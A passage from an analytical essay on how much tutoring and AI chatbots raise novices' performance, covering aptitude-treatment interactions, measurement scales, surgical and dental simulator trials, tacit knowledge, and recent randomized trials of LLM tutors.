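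Richard Snow, who wrote the standard book on the subject with Cronbach, was a little more hopeful. His *Research on Aptitudes* (1976) reports their joint conclusion that the interactions exist, but that few were well understood and none could yet be used in teaching.

Studies that match teaching methods to students' traits have given inconsistent results. In 1971 Domino found that college students who preferred independence learned more from an instructor who encouraged it, while students inclined to conform learned more in a structured course. In 1976 Peterson tested a related contrast with 94 high-school pupils over two weeks and found a similar pattern, but only some of the seven other classes she compared fitted her predictions. Porteus followed 56 students through year-long courses in economics and educational philosophy. Domino's pattern appeared on the second economics test and faintly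 on the first philosophy test, but not on the later ones. General ability, the characteristic closest to starting skill, changed the ranking of Peterson's teaching methods only in combination with anxiety. That more complicated pattern held up better in Porteus's courses.

In 1941 Anderson reported that arithmetic drill suited able pupils and that teaching the meaning of the operations suited weak ones, but this finding was probably an illusion. According to Preacher and Sterba (2019), *Aptitude-by-Treatment Interactions in Research on Educational Interventions*, Cronbach and Webb reanalysed the data in 1975 and found no statistically significant interaction between ability and teaching method within classrooms. There were too few classrooms to estimate the interaction between them.

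According to von Hippel and Schuetze, four large projects that repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and social science reproduced about half of the main effects but only one in five interactions. The median interaction in psychology is about 0.05 SD, much smaller than the average effect of tutoring, so most studies are too small to detect one. Researchers then test many interactions and report the few that are statistically significant. If a study has an 18% chance of detecting a true interaction, which is typical, and researchers test five false interactions for every true one, 58% of the significant results will be false.

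The evidence is better for one interaction between starting skill and teaching method. Phonics lessons, which teach children to match letters to sounds, should help mainly children who cannot yet do this, and several small and medium-sized studies found this pattern. But one large observational study found no such interaction.

Trials of tutoring and small-group teaching are split in the same way. Preacher and Sterba comment on seven randomized trials in early reading and mathematics. Pupils with the lowest starting scores gained most in a reading trial of one-to-one tutoring and in a mathematics trial with groups of two or five. In a vocabulary programme, children who already knew more words gained more. Another mathematics trial found similar gains at every starting level.

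Six of the seven trials restricted the range of starting skill, mostly by recruiting low performers, which makes it harder to detect any effect of starting skill on the gain. The review by Kraft and colleagues has the same weakness, because most of its trials also targeted low performers. An uplift trial that recruits only novices cannot show how the gain changes with skill either.

A forecaster should therefore start by assuming that help raises the performance of beginners and better-prepared people by about the same number of standard deviations, and depart from that only on strong evidence. The expertise-reversal figures are a reason to lower the estimate for people who are already expert at a task, but they give much less reason to use different estimates for different kinds of novice.

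### The same shift on three scales

As the earlier table for 0.5 SD showed, the risk ratio for a fixed gain in ability shrinks as the starting success rate rises, but the gain in percentage points can grow. The older review of tutoring by Nickow and colleagues found an average effect of 0.37 SD, which the earlier formula converts to an odds ratio of about 1.96. A person who would succeed 5% of the time has odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 1.96 gives odds of 0.103, which is a success rate of about 9%. A person who would succeed half the time has odds of 1, which become 1.96, or a success rate of about 66%. The table adds two more starting points.

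| Success without help | Success with help | Gain in percentage points | Risk ratio | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 4 | 1.9 | 5% |
| 20% | 33% | 13 | 1.6 | 16% |
| 50% | 66% | 16 | 1.3 | 32% |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | 1.05 | 46% |

All four people improved by the same amount on the underlying scale of ability. The person who started at 5% gained most by risk ratio, the person who started at 50% gained most in percentage points, and the person who started at 90% gained most by the share of failures removed. A headline such as "novices gain more" can therefore be true or false of the same data, depending on the measure used.

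Percentage points matter most when the question is how many more people will succeed. Among 100 people who start at 5%, help worth 0.37 SD produces about four additional successes. Among 100 who start at 50%, it produces about 16. The group starting at 5% gains fewer successes even though its risk ratio is higher, at 1.9 compared with 1.3. These figures assume a logistic curve. With a normal curve, 5% rises to about 10% and 50% rises to about 64%, so the comparison still holds.

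The last column is the normalized gain that Simonsmeier and colleagues used. They point out that it oddly gives the same value, 50%, to a learner who improves from 0% to 50% on a test and one who improves from 80% to 90%, although the first learned five times as much in absolute terms.

Von Hippel and Schuetze describe a study in which the choice of scale reversed a finding. Researchers followed children's reading through first grade and scored the same tests in two ways. Poor children fell further behind when the researchers counted correct answers, but caught up when they used a statistical estimate of reading ability from the same answers. This could happen because the two groups began at different levels, and one more correct answer corresponded to a larger gain in estimated ability at some levels than at others. Novices and experts also nearly always begin at different levels.

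Ceiling and floor effects also distort measured gains. Someone who already gets every question right cannot score higher, so an expert's gain will look like zero however much the help was worth. At the low end, a small measured gain can reflect a real lack of learning as well as a limit of the test. Preacher and Sterba suggest that learners with very little knowledge may lack the foundation to benefit from teaching at all, while very able learners master the material with or without it. In their hypothetical example, the middle third of learners gains most. This pattern isn't based on data, but it follows from the two accounts of how help works, since beginners may know too little to use the help and experts may have little need for it.

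Learners may all eventually reach the same level but at different speeds, in which case a test given too early will make it look as though the more able ones benefited more. If a trial stops after a few hours or weeks, researchers could mistake beginners' slow progress for a lasting limit.

### Complete beginners and people with adjacent training

The word "novice" covers two quite different kinds of people. Suppose two people must analyse data in a programming language that neither has used. One has never programmed, and the other has worked for years in a different language. Both are beginners by the narrow definition in the expertise-reversal research, and both should benefit from being shown the commands they lack. But the experienced programmer already has the knowledge to use that help, because they can describe an error precisely, recognise an implausible output and know that such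 a task usually breaks into smaller parts.

The evidence therefore suggests that a person with some adjacent training gains the most in percentage points, if they would sometimes succeed at the task alone. A complete beginner may well show the larger risk ratio, because almost any success is a large multiple of a rate near zero. There is no reliable evidence that either gains more in standard deviations. I inferred this from separate strands of research, since none of the studies above compares these two people directly, and I have moderate confidence in it at best.

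This might not hold, for two reasons. First, adjacent knowledge can mislead, as knowing whole numbers misleads children learning fractions. A person confident in a neighbouring field may overrule correct advice that a complete beginner would follow. Second, if the task is so hard that even people with adjacent training almost always fail, their starting success rate is also near zero, and much of their advantage in percentage points disappears.

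Many of the "novices" in the uplift trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues had scientific training, so they resemble an experienced programmer learning a new language more than someone who has never programmed. On tasks of moderate difficulty, they probably gained more percentage points than someone with no relevant training would with the same model.

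## Hands-on skills and the limits of instruction in words

Most of the evidence so far comes from pupils who answered questions on paper. Many of the tasks that worry governments also involve manual work, where a helper that can only talk may be much less useful. That depends on what goes wrong when someone tries to learn a physical skill from a description.

### Three kinds of task

A recall or reasoning task requires an answer, such as an explanation of why a bridge collapsed or a choice between two plans. A procedure on screen or paper requires a series of correct steps in symbols, such as fixing a computer network's settings or balancing a set of accounts. Physical execution requires movements that change something in the world, such as stitching a wound or shaping a tooth for a crown. Real projects usually mix all three.

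On a recall task, a novice can copy a chatbot's reply into the answer. When working on a computer, the novice can paste in the faulty settings and the error message, so the chatbot has the same evidence as the novice. In physical work, the chatbot depends on what the novice notices and reports, and the novice has to carry out its advice by hand.

A student learning to tie a surgical knot with only a chatbot for help can get a description of the loops in order, but must turn it into movements, and a word like "firmly" doesn't specify how hard to pull. If the knot slips, the cause may be the order of the loops, uneven tension or a thread that twisted at the wrong moment. A photograph shows the finished knot but not how the student pulled the thread, so the chatbot has to ask the student what happened.

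A student may not know what they are doing wrong. In trials of resuscitation training, learners who received real-time feedback compressed the chest more accurately than learners who received standard instruction. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, a review of those trials, attributes this to the difficulty of judging the depth and speed of one's own compressions. Depth and speed are simple quantities, and most faults in delicate work are harder to feel.

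Even after a correct diagnosis, the student still has to practice. *The Virtual Operative Assistant*, a paper on surgical training software, compares surgery to driving. After enough repetitions, a trainee can perform a task automatically, as experienced drivers do, but may still be unable to switch back to deliberate control when something unexpected happens, like a skid on ice. A chatbot can supply the understanding that helps in those moments, but the practice needed to make the movements fluent takes as long as it did before.

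If a student tells a chatbot only that the knot slipped, the student gets answer-based feedback, which had less than half the effect of step-based feedback in VanLehn's comparison.

A verbal tutor may help less with physical work because movements are hard to describe in words, or because the tutor cannot correct steps it cannot see. These explanations lead to different predictions for a tutor that can measure every movement. If the missing view is the problem, such a tutor should do about as well in surgery as in algebra.

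### Sixteen weeks of computer troubleshooting

Some of the largest gains in any evaluation of tutoring come from teaching a procedural skill that leaves a complete record on a screen. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, funded the Digital Tutor, a program that trained US Navy computer technicians. The software was meant to reproduce the abilities of recognised experts who were also good one-to-one tutors.

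IDA, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government, compared three groups of 12 sailors. One group had taken the 16-week Digital Tutor course, another had taken 35 weeks of the Navy's usual training, and the third had an average of 9.2 years' experience in the fleet. All of them did six hours of troubleshooting and four hours of written tests. The science news site ZME Science quotes the results of the troubleshooting, which the sailors did in teams:

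| Group | Problems attempted | Problems solved | Share solved | Average score (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Tutor, 16 weeks | 140 | 104 | 74% | 3.78 (1.91) |
| Fleet technicians | 100 | 52 | 52% | 2.00 (2.26) |
| Usual training, 35 weeks | 87 | 33 | 38% | 1.41 (2.09) |

The Digital Tutor teams solved about three times as many problems as the teams with the usual training, and twice as many as technicians with years of experience. *A Digital Tutor for Accelerating Technical Expertise* (Fletcher and Casebeer, 2014) reports effect sizes of up to 3.00 SD over the usual training.

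The table supports smaller figures. The average scores of the tutored and conventionally trained teams differ by 2.37 points, about 1.2 SD of the scores on single problems. The shares of problems solved give an odds ratio of 4.7, which the earlier formula converts to 0.86 SD. Scores on a single problem vary more than a person's total over many problems, because problems differ in difficulty and luck affects the result. The same advantage is therefore a larger number of SDs when the evaluator divides by the spread of totals. The share solved also leaves out that the Digital Tutor teams got through 60% more problems. Even the smallest of these figures is above the range that the wider tutoring evidence supports.

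Tutoring alone may not explain this result. The groups were small, and teammates' results are not independent. IDA compared whole courses, so better topic choices or more practice on realistic faults could explain part of the gap. The course also lasted 16 weeks, far longer than most people would spend with a chatbot before starting a task. Still, the result shows that a novice can outperform experienced workers within months on a skill where software can follow every command the learner types.

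### Simulated surgery with a tutor that measures every movement

Surgical simulators allow the same close observation of physical skill. A laboratory at McGill University has run three randomized trials on a simulator in which medical students remove a virtual brain tumour. The students hold two handles that push back as real instruments would. Software reads their movements every 0.2 seconds and gives a score from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

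Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, randomly assigned 70 students to three groups. Between attempts, one group received automatic feedback on measures such as bleeding and the force they applied. Another spoke to a senior trainee surgeon who had watched the operation remotely on a screen and followed a script. The control group had five minutes to reflect alone.

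By the fifth attempt, the average scores were 0.14 for the AI group, −0.62 for the group taught remotely by an expert and −0.56 for the control group, which got no feedback. Judging from the reported confidence intervals, the AI group's lead over the controls was about 2.5 SD, more than Bloom found. The students then did a longer and more realistic operation, and surgeons who did not know which group each student was in rated the videos on a seven-point scale. The averages were 4.63 for the AI group, 4.40 for the remotely taught group and 3.86 for the controls. The AI group scored about 0.7 SD above the controls and the remotely taught group about 0.5 SD, but neither difference was statistically significant.

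The choice of test explains much of this gap, as it did for Bloom. The laboratory that built the tutor also built the scoring software, which still put the AI group far ahead on the realistic operation. A student who learns to score well on one program will probably score well on a closely related one. But the human ratings have a weakness too. In the laboratory's next trial, the two expert raters' scores correlated at only 0.26, and their exact ratings matched barely more often than chance. Noisy ratings make any real effect look smaller in SDs, so the true benefit probably lies between the two figures, closer to the ratings.

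That next trial also gave the human teachers a fairer chance. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) put the instructor in the room, free to speak during the operation and demonstrate afterwards. The AI tutor also spoke during the operation, and a comparison group saw only their scores afterwards. Of the 97 students, those with the AI tutor were ahead on the fifth practice attempt. On the realistic operation, the three groups' scores did not differ reliably (−0.23 with the AI tutor, −0.26 with the instructor and −0.34 with scores only). Blinded ratings were 4.30, 4.11 and 3.47 respectively, and only the AI group was rated reliably higher than the scores-only group.

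The clearest test of the role of words came from Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*. The software detected errors for all 87 students, so the quality of observation was the same throughout. What changed was how the student heard about the error:

- A computer voice gave a fixed instruction.
- A trainee surgeon in the room read out the same fixed instruction.
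- A trainee surgeon received the same alert but could put the advice in any words and adapt it to the student.

On the realistic operation, which everyone did without help, average scores were −0.35 for the computer-voice group, −0.32 for the group that heard a person read the script, and −0.14 for the group with tailored advice. Tailored advice outperformed the computer voice by about 0.7 SD. Hearing a person read the script helped in one practice attempt but made almost no difference in the realistic operation. Stock phrases, even when based on good observation, therefore missed much of the benefit of tailored advice. A language model can tailor its wording, which this software could not, and that counts in favour of chatbots if they have equally good information about the error. An important weakness of the trial is that a single trainee surgeon taught everyone in the tailored group, so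 that person's talent for teaching may explain some of the gain.

In pooled results, AI tutors and human teachers are about equally effective. Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, combined three trials with 281 students and found no significant difference, although the results on the machine score conflicted sharply. In the one trial from outside McGill, the 41 students with an AI tutor averaged 3.90 on expert ratings and the 41 with a human tutor averaged 4.20, which was also not a significant difference. Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, found an advantage of 0.20 rating points for AI tutoring across four studies with 268 people, but they warn that it depends on one study with a high risk of bias.

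VanLehn's plateau therefore appears to hold for hand skills too, as long as sensors track the learner's hands. This is evidence against the view that the decline occurs because the work is physical.

A larger review, *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* (Che, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), pooled randomized trials of AI in clinical skills training. AI training beat traditional teaching by 0.55 SD in surgery and other invasive procedures, and by 0.47 SD when the AI analysed images. For language models, the difference from traditional teaching was not statistically significant. The review concludes that image-based systems have the advantage.

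The average effect across all ten trials with skill scores contradicts that reading. It was 0.80 SD, higher than the average for invasive procedures or for image-based systems. The remaining trials must therefore have had a larger average effect, and their results missed significance because they were few and inconsistent. They also tested different skills. Their language models mostly played patients or helped students take medical histories, which is verbal work. The review therefore provides good evidence that image-based AI helps with procedures, but almost no evidence about how well chatbots help with them.

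### Chatbots that cannot see the work

Two trials from Wuhan University in China tested chatbots on a hand skill. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Application Capability of ChatGPT as an Instructor in Skills Education*, gave 187 dental students a week to learn a procedure from videos. About half could also ask questions of ChatGPT-3.5, an early model that is very weak by current standards. On a simulator that scored them automatically, the ChatGPT group averaged 73.12 out of 100 and the video-only group 65.54, a difference of about 0.67 SD.

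Almost all of the gain went to students with low spatial ability, as measured before the training by a test of how well they could imagine objects rotating. Those students scored 70.20 with ChatGPT and 55.41 without it, while students with high spatial ability scored 76.58 and 73.89. Interactions like this often fail to replicate, but this one is large, with the two gains differing by 12 points, about 3.6 times the standard error of that difference. *Status of the application of artificial intelligence (AI) in robotic surgical skills*, a review of robotic surgery training, describes a similar result, in which AI feedback on needle handling helped trainees who started with low scores.

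The second trial, *Effects of Generative AI–Supported Virtual Reality Dental Skill Training* (Wen, Wen and colleagues, 2026), compared ChatGPT with human instructors. In it, 123 dental students practised shaping teeth on a simulator for an hour a day over a week. Half could ask instructors in the room for help as often as they liked, and the other half could ask ChatGPT, which ran on a separate computer with no connection to the simulator. Two experts who did not know which group each student was in marked a 30-minute practical test. The ChatGPT group averaged 77.25 and the instructor group 67.39, a difference of 0.70 SD.

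Students apparently did better with help from a chatbot that could not see their work than with help from teachers who could. If the result is right, seeing the work matters much less to tutoring than the surgical trials suggest. There are several reasons for caution. Both groups got help when they asked for it, so instructors who noticed a fault may not have been expected to step in. Students may also ask a chatbot things they would be embarrassed to ask a teacher, but nobody recorded how much they used it. Research assistants checked ChatGPT's answers for errors, a protection that a person working alone would not have.

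The groups may also have differed from the start. After the training, the ChatGPT group scored 0.59 to 0.76 SD higher on three tests of spatial ability. The students did not take these tests beforehand, and a week of advice about teeth is unlikely to improve general spatial ability that much. Scores on the easiest of the three correlated at 0.59 with scores on the practical test. If the 0.76 SD gap on that test existed before the training, it would by itself predict a gap of about 0.45 SD in the practical test (0.59 × 0.76). That would leave about 0.25 SD for ChatGPT. By this rough calculation, the chatbot's real advantage over the teachers could be well under half of what the trial reports.

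The control group in the earlier trial by Huang and colleagues happened to contain more students with high spatial ability, so chance differences in that ability cannot explain the result. That trial measured what ChatGPT adds to a video, while the later one measured what it adds over a teacher. A gain over a video is more plausible than a gain over a teacher. The comparison with video is also closer to the one in uplift trials, whose control groups can watch videos online.

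All the students in both trials were in the last two years of a five-year dental degree and had studied the theory, so none were complete beginners. They knew the names of the instruments and the steps, so they could ask precise questions and understand the answers. They resemble the experienced programmer learning a new language, who should gain the most percentage points from help.

### Who can detect the fault

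Neither version of the decline fits all of these results. The surgical trials show that tutors can teach hand skills well when sensors follow the hands, and the dental trials suggest that a chatbot can help without any view at all. The table sets out the main comparisons, with effects in SDs estimated from the reported averages and spreads:

| Trial | Learners | What the tutor could observe | Comparison | Approximate effect |
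|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fazlollahi and colleagues | 70 medical students | Every movement, by sensor | AI tutor against no feedback | 0.7 SD on blinded ratings, 2.5 SD on the machine score |
| Fazlollahi and colleagues | The same students | The operation on a screen | Remote expert against no feedback | 0.5 SD on blinded ratings, none on the machine score |
| Yilmaz and colleagues | 97 medical students | Every movement, by sensor, or the student in person | AI tutor against instructor in the room | No reliable difference on the realistic operation |
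| Giglio and colleagues | 87 medical students | Every movement, by sensor | Tailored human advice against fixed AI advice | 0.7 SD on the machine score |
| Huang and colleagues | 187 dental students | Nothing | Chatbot and video against video | 0.7 SD on the simulator's score |
| Wen and colleagues | 123 dental students | Nothing | Chatbot against teachers on request | 0.7 SD on blinded ratings, perhaps 0.25 SD after allowing for spatial ability |

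The results fit better if learning depends on whether anyone, including the learner, can detect a fault soon after it happens. On the dental simulator, students could see the tooth they were shaping on a large display, tell at once when they had cut too much, and then describe the problem to a chatbot. In resuscitation training, learners cannot easily tell how deep they are pressing, so a device that measures the depth helps them a great deal.

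*The role of digital teaching methods in supporting practical skills training*, a review of teaching for the health professions, describes a study with a similar result. Students practised stitching wounds and repeated the task the next day. Those who received feedback with a video of their own work improved, while those who received only the usual spoken feedback did not improve overall, and their knots became less secure. Both groups had teachers who could judge the work. The video probably helped because it let students see their faults as well as hear about them.

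A chatbot should therefore help least with physical work whose faults are invisible or appear only much later, because the learner has nothing to describe and a camera has nothing to record. Simulators avoid this problem by showing or measuring errors as they happen. All of these trials used simulators, so their effects of about 0.5 to 0.7 SD probably overstate how much a chatbot would help in a real workshop or laboratory. Even so, the evidence does not support the assumption that verbal instruction is useless for hand skills.

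Photographs and video can show a model part of a novice's work, and most of the novices who had a model in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used images this way. Images show shape, colour and position well, but they show force poorly and cannot show smell.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The student with the slipping knot lacks what philosophers and sociologists call tacit knowledge. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face in a crowd or balance on a bicycle without being able to say how. If much of a skill is tacit, a novice can't learn it from a book or a chatbot and has to work beside someone who already has it.

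The best-known case comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who in the early 1970s followed British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser whose design had been published. No laboratory succeeded from published articles alone. Those that succeeded had personal contact with people who had already built a working laser, and even that was not always enough. Some of the missing knowledge was ordinary. For example, the length of one electrical connection mattered a great deal, but nobody had thought to put it in an article. Builders who copied a working machine got the length right without knowing that it mattered.

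Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in 1995. They argued that designers relied on judgement gained from experience and passed on in person. In their view, the weapons could in part be "uninvented" if the work stopped and that generation retired, because some of the ability would disappear even though the documents survived.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a related argument. She found that state biological weapons programmes with large budgets progressed slowly and seldom achieved what their leaders had expected. Living material behaves unpredictably, so the work depends on specialised experience and on managers who let experienced people work together and learn from one another. Revill and Jefferson add that discussions of biological weapons often give tacit knowledge little attention. In *Tacit Knowledge*, the essayist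 Abi Olvera applies the argument to the debate about AI. She holds that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship, because delicate procedures rely on muscle and sensory memory.

The historical cases are good evidence that documents alone were not enough, but weaker evidence about chatbots. A language model can answer questions, as the helpful colleague in Collins's study could, but a journal article cannot. Secrecy and poor management also held back the state programmes, and would have done so even if every skill had been easy to write down. None of the cases shows how much further the same people would have got with a patient adviser who had read everything in print.

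In later work, Collins distinguishes knowledge that people could state but have not, knowledge that depends on the body, and knowledge that comes only from belonging to a community. The length of the laser's connection was of the first kind, and once someone had noticed it, a single sentence was enough to pass it on. Balancing on a bicycle depends on the body, while judging which result a field would find convincing comes from belonging to that field.

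This distinction gives critics of the tacit-knowledge barrier their strongest reply. If much of what novices lack is merely unstated, better communication can supply it. Revill and Jefferson concluded, before chatbots existed, that information and communications technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. The post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the small laboratory decisions and troubleshooting steps that papers' methods sections leave out, and discusses whether AI meaningfully lowers that barrier. A person could state many of those decisions if asked the right question.

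An experiment published in October 2026 shows that a model can sometimes state such knowledge better than the people who have it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used 700 written exchanges between mathematics tutors and young pupils, each ending in a pupil's mistake. Each exchange came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. They showed a sample of these to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to write out the steps by which the experts chose their replies.

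Then 456 people who had never tutored mathematics each replied to five new mistakes. Some worked from the model's steps, some from steps that expert teachers had described in interviews, and some from examples with no explanation. The model's steps, drawn from real exchanges, narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than the experts' own steps did. The model had mainly picked up how experts phrase a reply. GPT-4o also graded the replies, and eight experienced tutors rated a sample to check its grading.

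The experiment confirms Polanyi's remark and weakens the conclusion people usually draw from it. Experts could not fully describe what they did, but a model could extract the information from their behaviour and pass it on. However, the task suited the method unusually well, because a tutor's written reply is a complete record of the expert's performance, and the novice also had to produce a written reply. A transcript of a surgeon at work would leave out almost everything the surgeon's hands did.

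In principle, sensors could record manual skill as transcripts recorded tutoring. *The Virtual Operative Assistant* argues that measurement lets teachers identify parts of a skill that are too complex for them to notice unaided, and the McGill tutors compare a student's movements with recorded expert performance. But this requires instrumented recordings of experts doing the particular task, and the learner needs the same instruments. A novice using a general chatbot at an ordinary bench has neither the recordings nor the instruments. Novices in Giglio's trial also gained more when a person interpreted the sensor data for them, so good measurements alone do not ensure good advice.

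A chatbot is likely to remove much of the barrier posed by unstated details, since it can answer a novice's questions as they arise and suggest causes of failure the novice had not considered. It can do little about physical skill beyond advising the novice how to practise. People who stress tacit knowledge and people who dismiss it mostly disagree about how much of a real task depends on unstated details and how much on physical skill. Experiments on simulators and on written replies cannot settle that disagreement, because simulators make hidden faults visible and written replies require no manual skill. Trials in which novices handle real materials come much closer to settling it.

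## Language models as tutors and as assistants

The tutoring figures so far come mostly from human tutors or from software whose designers had worked out the right steps in advance. Researchers have recently run the same kind of trial with language models, so we can check whether a chatbot has roughly the effect we would expect from the older studies, around 0.35 SD. Most of these trials test learners once they no longer have access to the model. People who use AI at work usually keep the model open, and studies of their output have produced different results.

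### Chatbots in the tutor's place

The best-known trial took place in a physics course at Harvard. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, split 194 students into two groups. One group attended a class in which students solved problems together and got feedback from the teachers, while the other studied the same material at home with a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The groups swapped the next week. Students with the AI tutor improved about twice as much between short tests before and after the lesson, and they spent less time on it. The journal version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), reports an advantage of 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations.

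That is close to Bloom's result, and some of the same explanations apply. The test came straight after the lesson and covered exactly what the lesson had taught. The tutor was also unusually well prepared. According to the broadcaster KQED, Kestin gave it the feedback notes he planned to use in class and told it to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer. Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, adds that the tutor's prompts contained step-by-step solutions, so the model did not have to work out its own. A general chatbot has none of this preparation.

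*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a much larger trial from the company Handshake AI, used ordinary models with little preparation. It tested 2,383 adults on questions like those in the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Between two tests, participants spent an hour working with one of 13 AI tutors, working with a human tutor on a video call, or watching videos unrelated to the exam. Those with an AI tutor gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. Those with a human tutor gained 0.58 points more than those with an AI tutor, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

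The researchers state that 4.09 points equal a quarter of a standard deviation of the gains, so 6.15 points is about 0.38 SD. That is almost exactly the middle of the range for human tutoring. The comparison is loose because education researchers usually divide by the standard deviation of scores, not of gains. The control group also did no practice. An hour alone with practice questions would have helped them somewhat, and the trial cannot separate that benefit from the benefit of a tutor. An uplift trial whose control group had web access would find a smaller gap, because those participants would do better than ones watching unrelated videos.

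The strength of the model mattered little. Six of the AI tutors each matched the human tutors within the margin the researchers had set, including Gemma 4 31B, a small model that anyone can download and that cost about seven cents a session. For material at this level, better models will probably not add much to what a tutor can teach in an hour. They could matter more for harder subjects, where a weak model makes more mistakes.

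### Chatbots in real courses

In these two trials, the researchers arranged the students' sessions with the tutor. In schools, the results depend heavily on who decides when students use the model.

Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI left that decision to teachers in Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed it. An outside organisation wrote the tests. Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 SD more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488).

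About 69% of the pupils reached the planned 12 hours of use, and the team estimates that those 12 hours produced a gain of 0.38 SD. This is roughly the average effect divided by the share of pupils who reached 12 hours, as in the earlier formula, and it assumes that the others gained nothing. The team also estimates a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, which gives only 0.19 SD for 12 hours. The real figure is probably between the two.

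Pupils who started with stronger mathematical skills gained more, with each additional standard deviation of initial skill raising the benefit by 0.195 SD. The evidence for this is fairly strong within the trial (p = 0.002). A pupil one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45 SD, and a pupil one standard deviation below it about 0.06 SD. The team suspects that reading ability, motivation and familiarity with computers held the weaker pupils back, which would fit the idea that people need some knowledge to use help well.

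*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports much smaller gains from a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, a free learning website, during a daily remedial session. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, gave hints and asked questions but withheld answers. Being assigned to the program raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, and a full year of active participation raised them by about 0.14 SD. Earlier studies of the website without an AI tutor had found similar gains per hour of practice, so the tutor may have added nothing.

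The tutor was free and one click away in sessions that pupils had to attend, and 96% of pupils sent it at least one message. But the median pupil sent no messages on two-thirds of practice days and consulted the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly one-word answers and clicks on suggested prompts. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor to start by itself.

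Pupils in other deployments have also made little use of AI tutors. LA School Report describes a study by a Stanford University centre in which pupils were supposed to spend an hour a week with an AI tutor but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that a keen student could use the technology as a good tutor, but most students do not. A person with a goal of their own is closer to that keen student than to the average pupil in Tennessee.

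Studies at universities have found effects in opposite directions. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied mathematics, statistics and business subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 55 classes to introduce the tools either immediately or a term later, then compared each class's exam scores with its own past results. The tools raised scores on supervised exams that allowed no AI by 0.32 SD (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer.

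*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in another randomized university trial. Students performed worse with an AI tutor built into their courses. Li and colleagues blame results like this on tools that universities choose centrally and give to everyone. That is plausible, but their trial did not test it, because it compared tools designed by instructors with whatever students were already using, not with tools chosen by the university. Differences in grading, students or courses could also explain part of the gap between the two trials' results.

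| Trial | Learners | How they used the model | Effect once the model was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 Harvard students | A set lesson with a specially prepared tutor | 0.73 to 1.3 SD |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383 adults | A set hour with a general model | About 0.38 SD of gains |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students at 19 universities | Tools designed by their own instructor | 0.32 SD |
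| *Teaching with Gemini* | 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone | Lessons led by a teacher | 0.26 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools | Optional help during required practice | 0.06 to 0.08 SD for the whole program |

The effects in the middle of this table are similar to those of human tutoring, and smaller trials find similar effects. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that pupils revising for British science exams with an AI tutor scored 0.33 SD higher than pupils who revised as usual, although 31% of the pupils dropped out before the final test, with more dropouts from the control group. When learners regularly use a model to study the material they will be tested on, a forecaster can expect an effect of about 0.2 to 0.4 SD.

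Supervision explains much of the difference between Sierra Leone and Tennessee, because pupils followed a teacher's instructions instead of deciding for themselves whether to ask for help. Some students with access to a model do worse than students without it, and this depends on what they ask the model to do, not on supervision.

### Better practice, worse exams

The clearest case of harm to learning comes from a Turkish high school. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand pupils four practice sessions in mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils solved practice problems and took an exam on the topic without any help. During practice, one group had only notes and textbooks, another had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, and a third had a version of GPT-4 that was instructed to give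 hints without revealing answers and given information from teachers about common mistakes.

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the tutoring version raised them by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, which never had AI. Those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the control group. The 127% gain and the 17% drop come from different versions of the tool, though popular accounts, such as that of Ramirez (2026), sometimes combine them.

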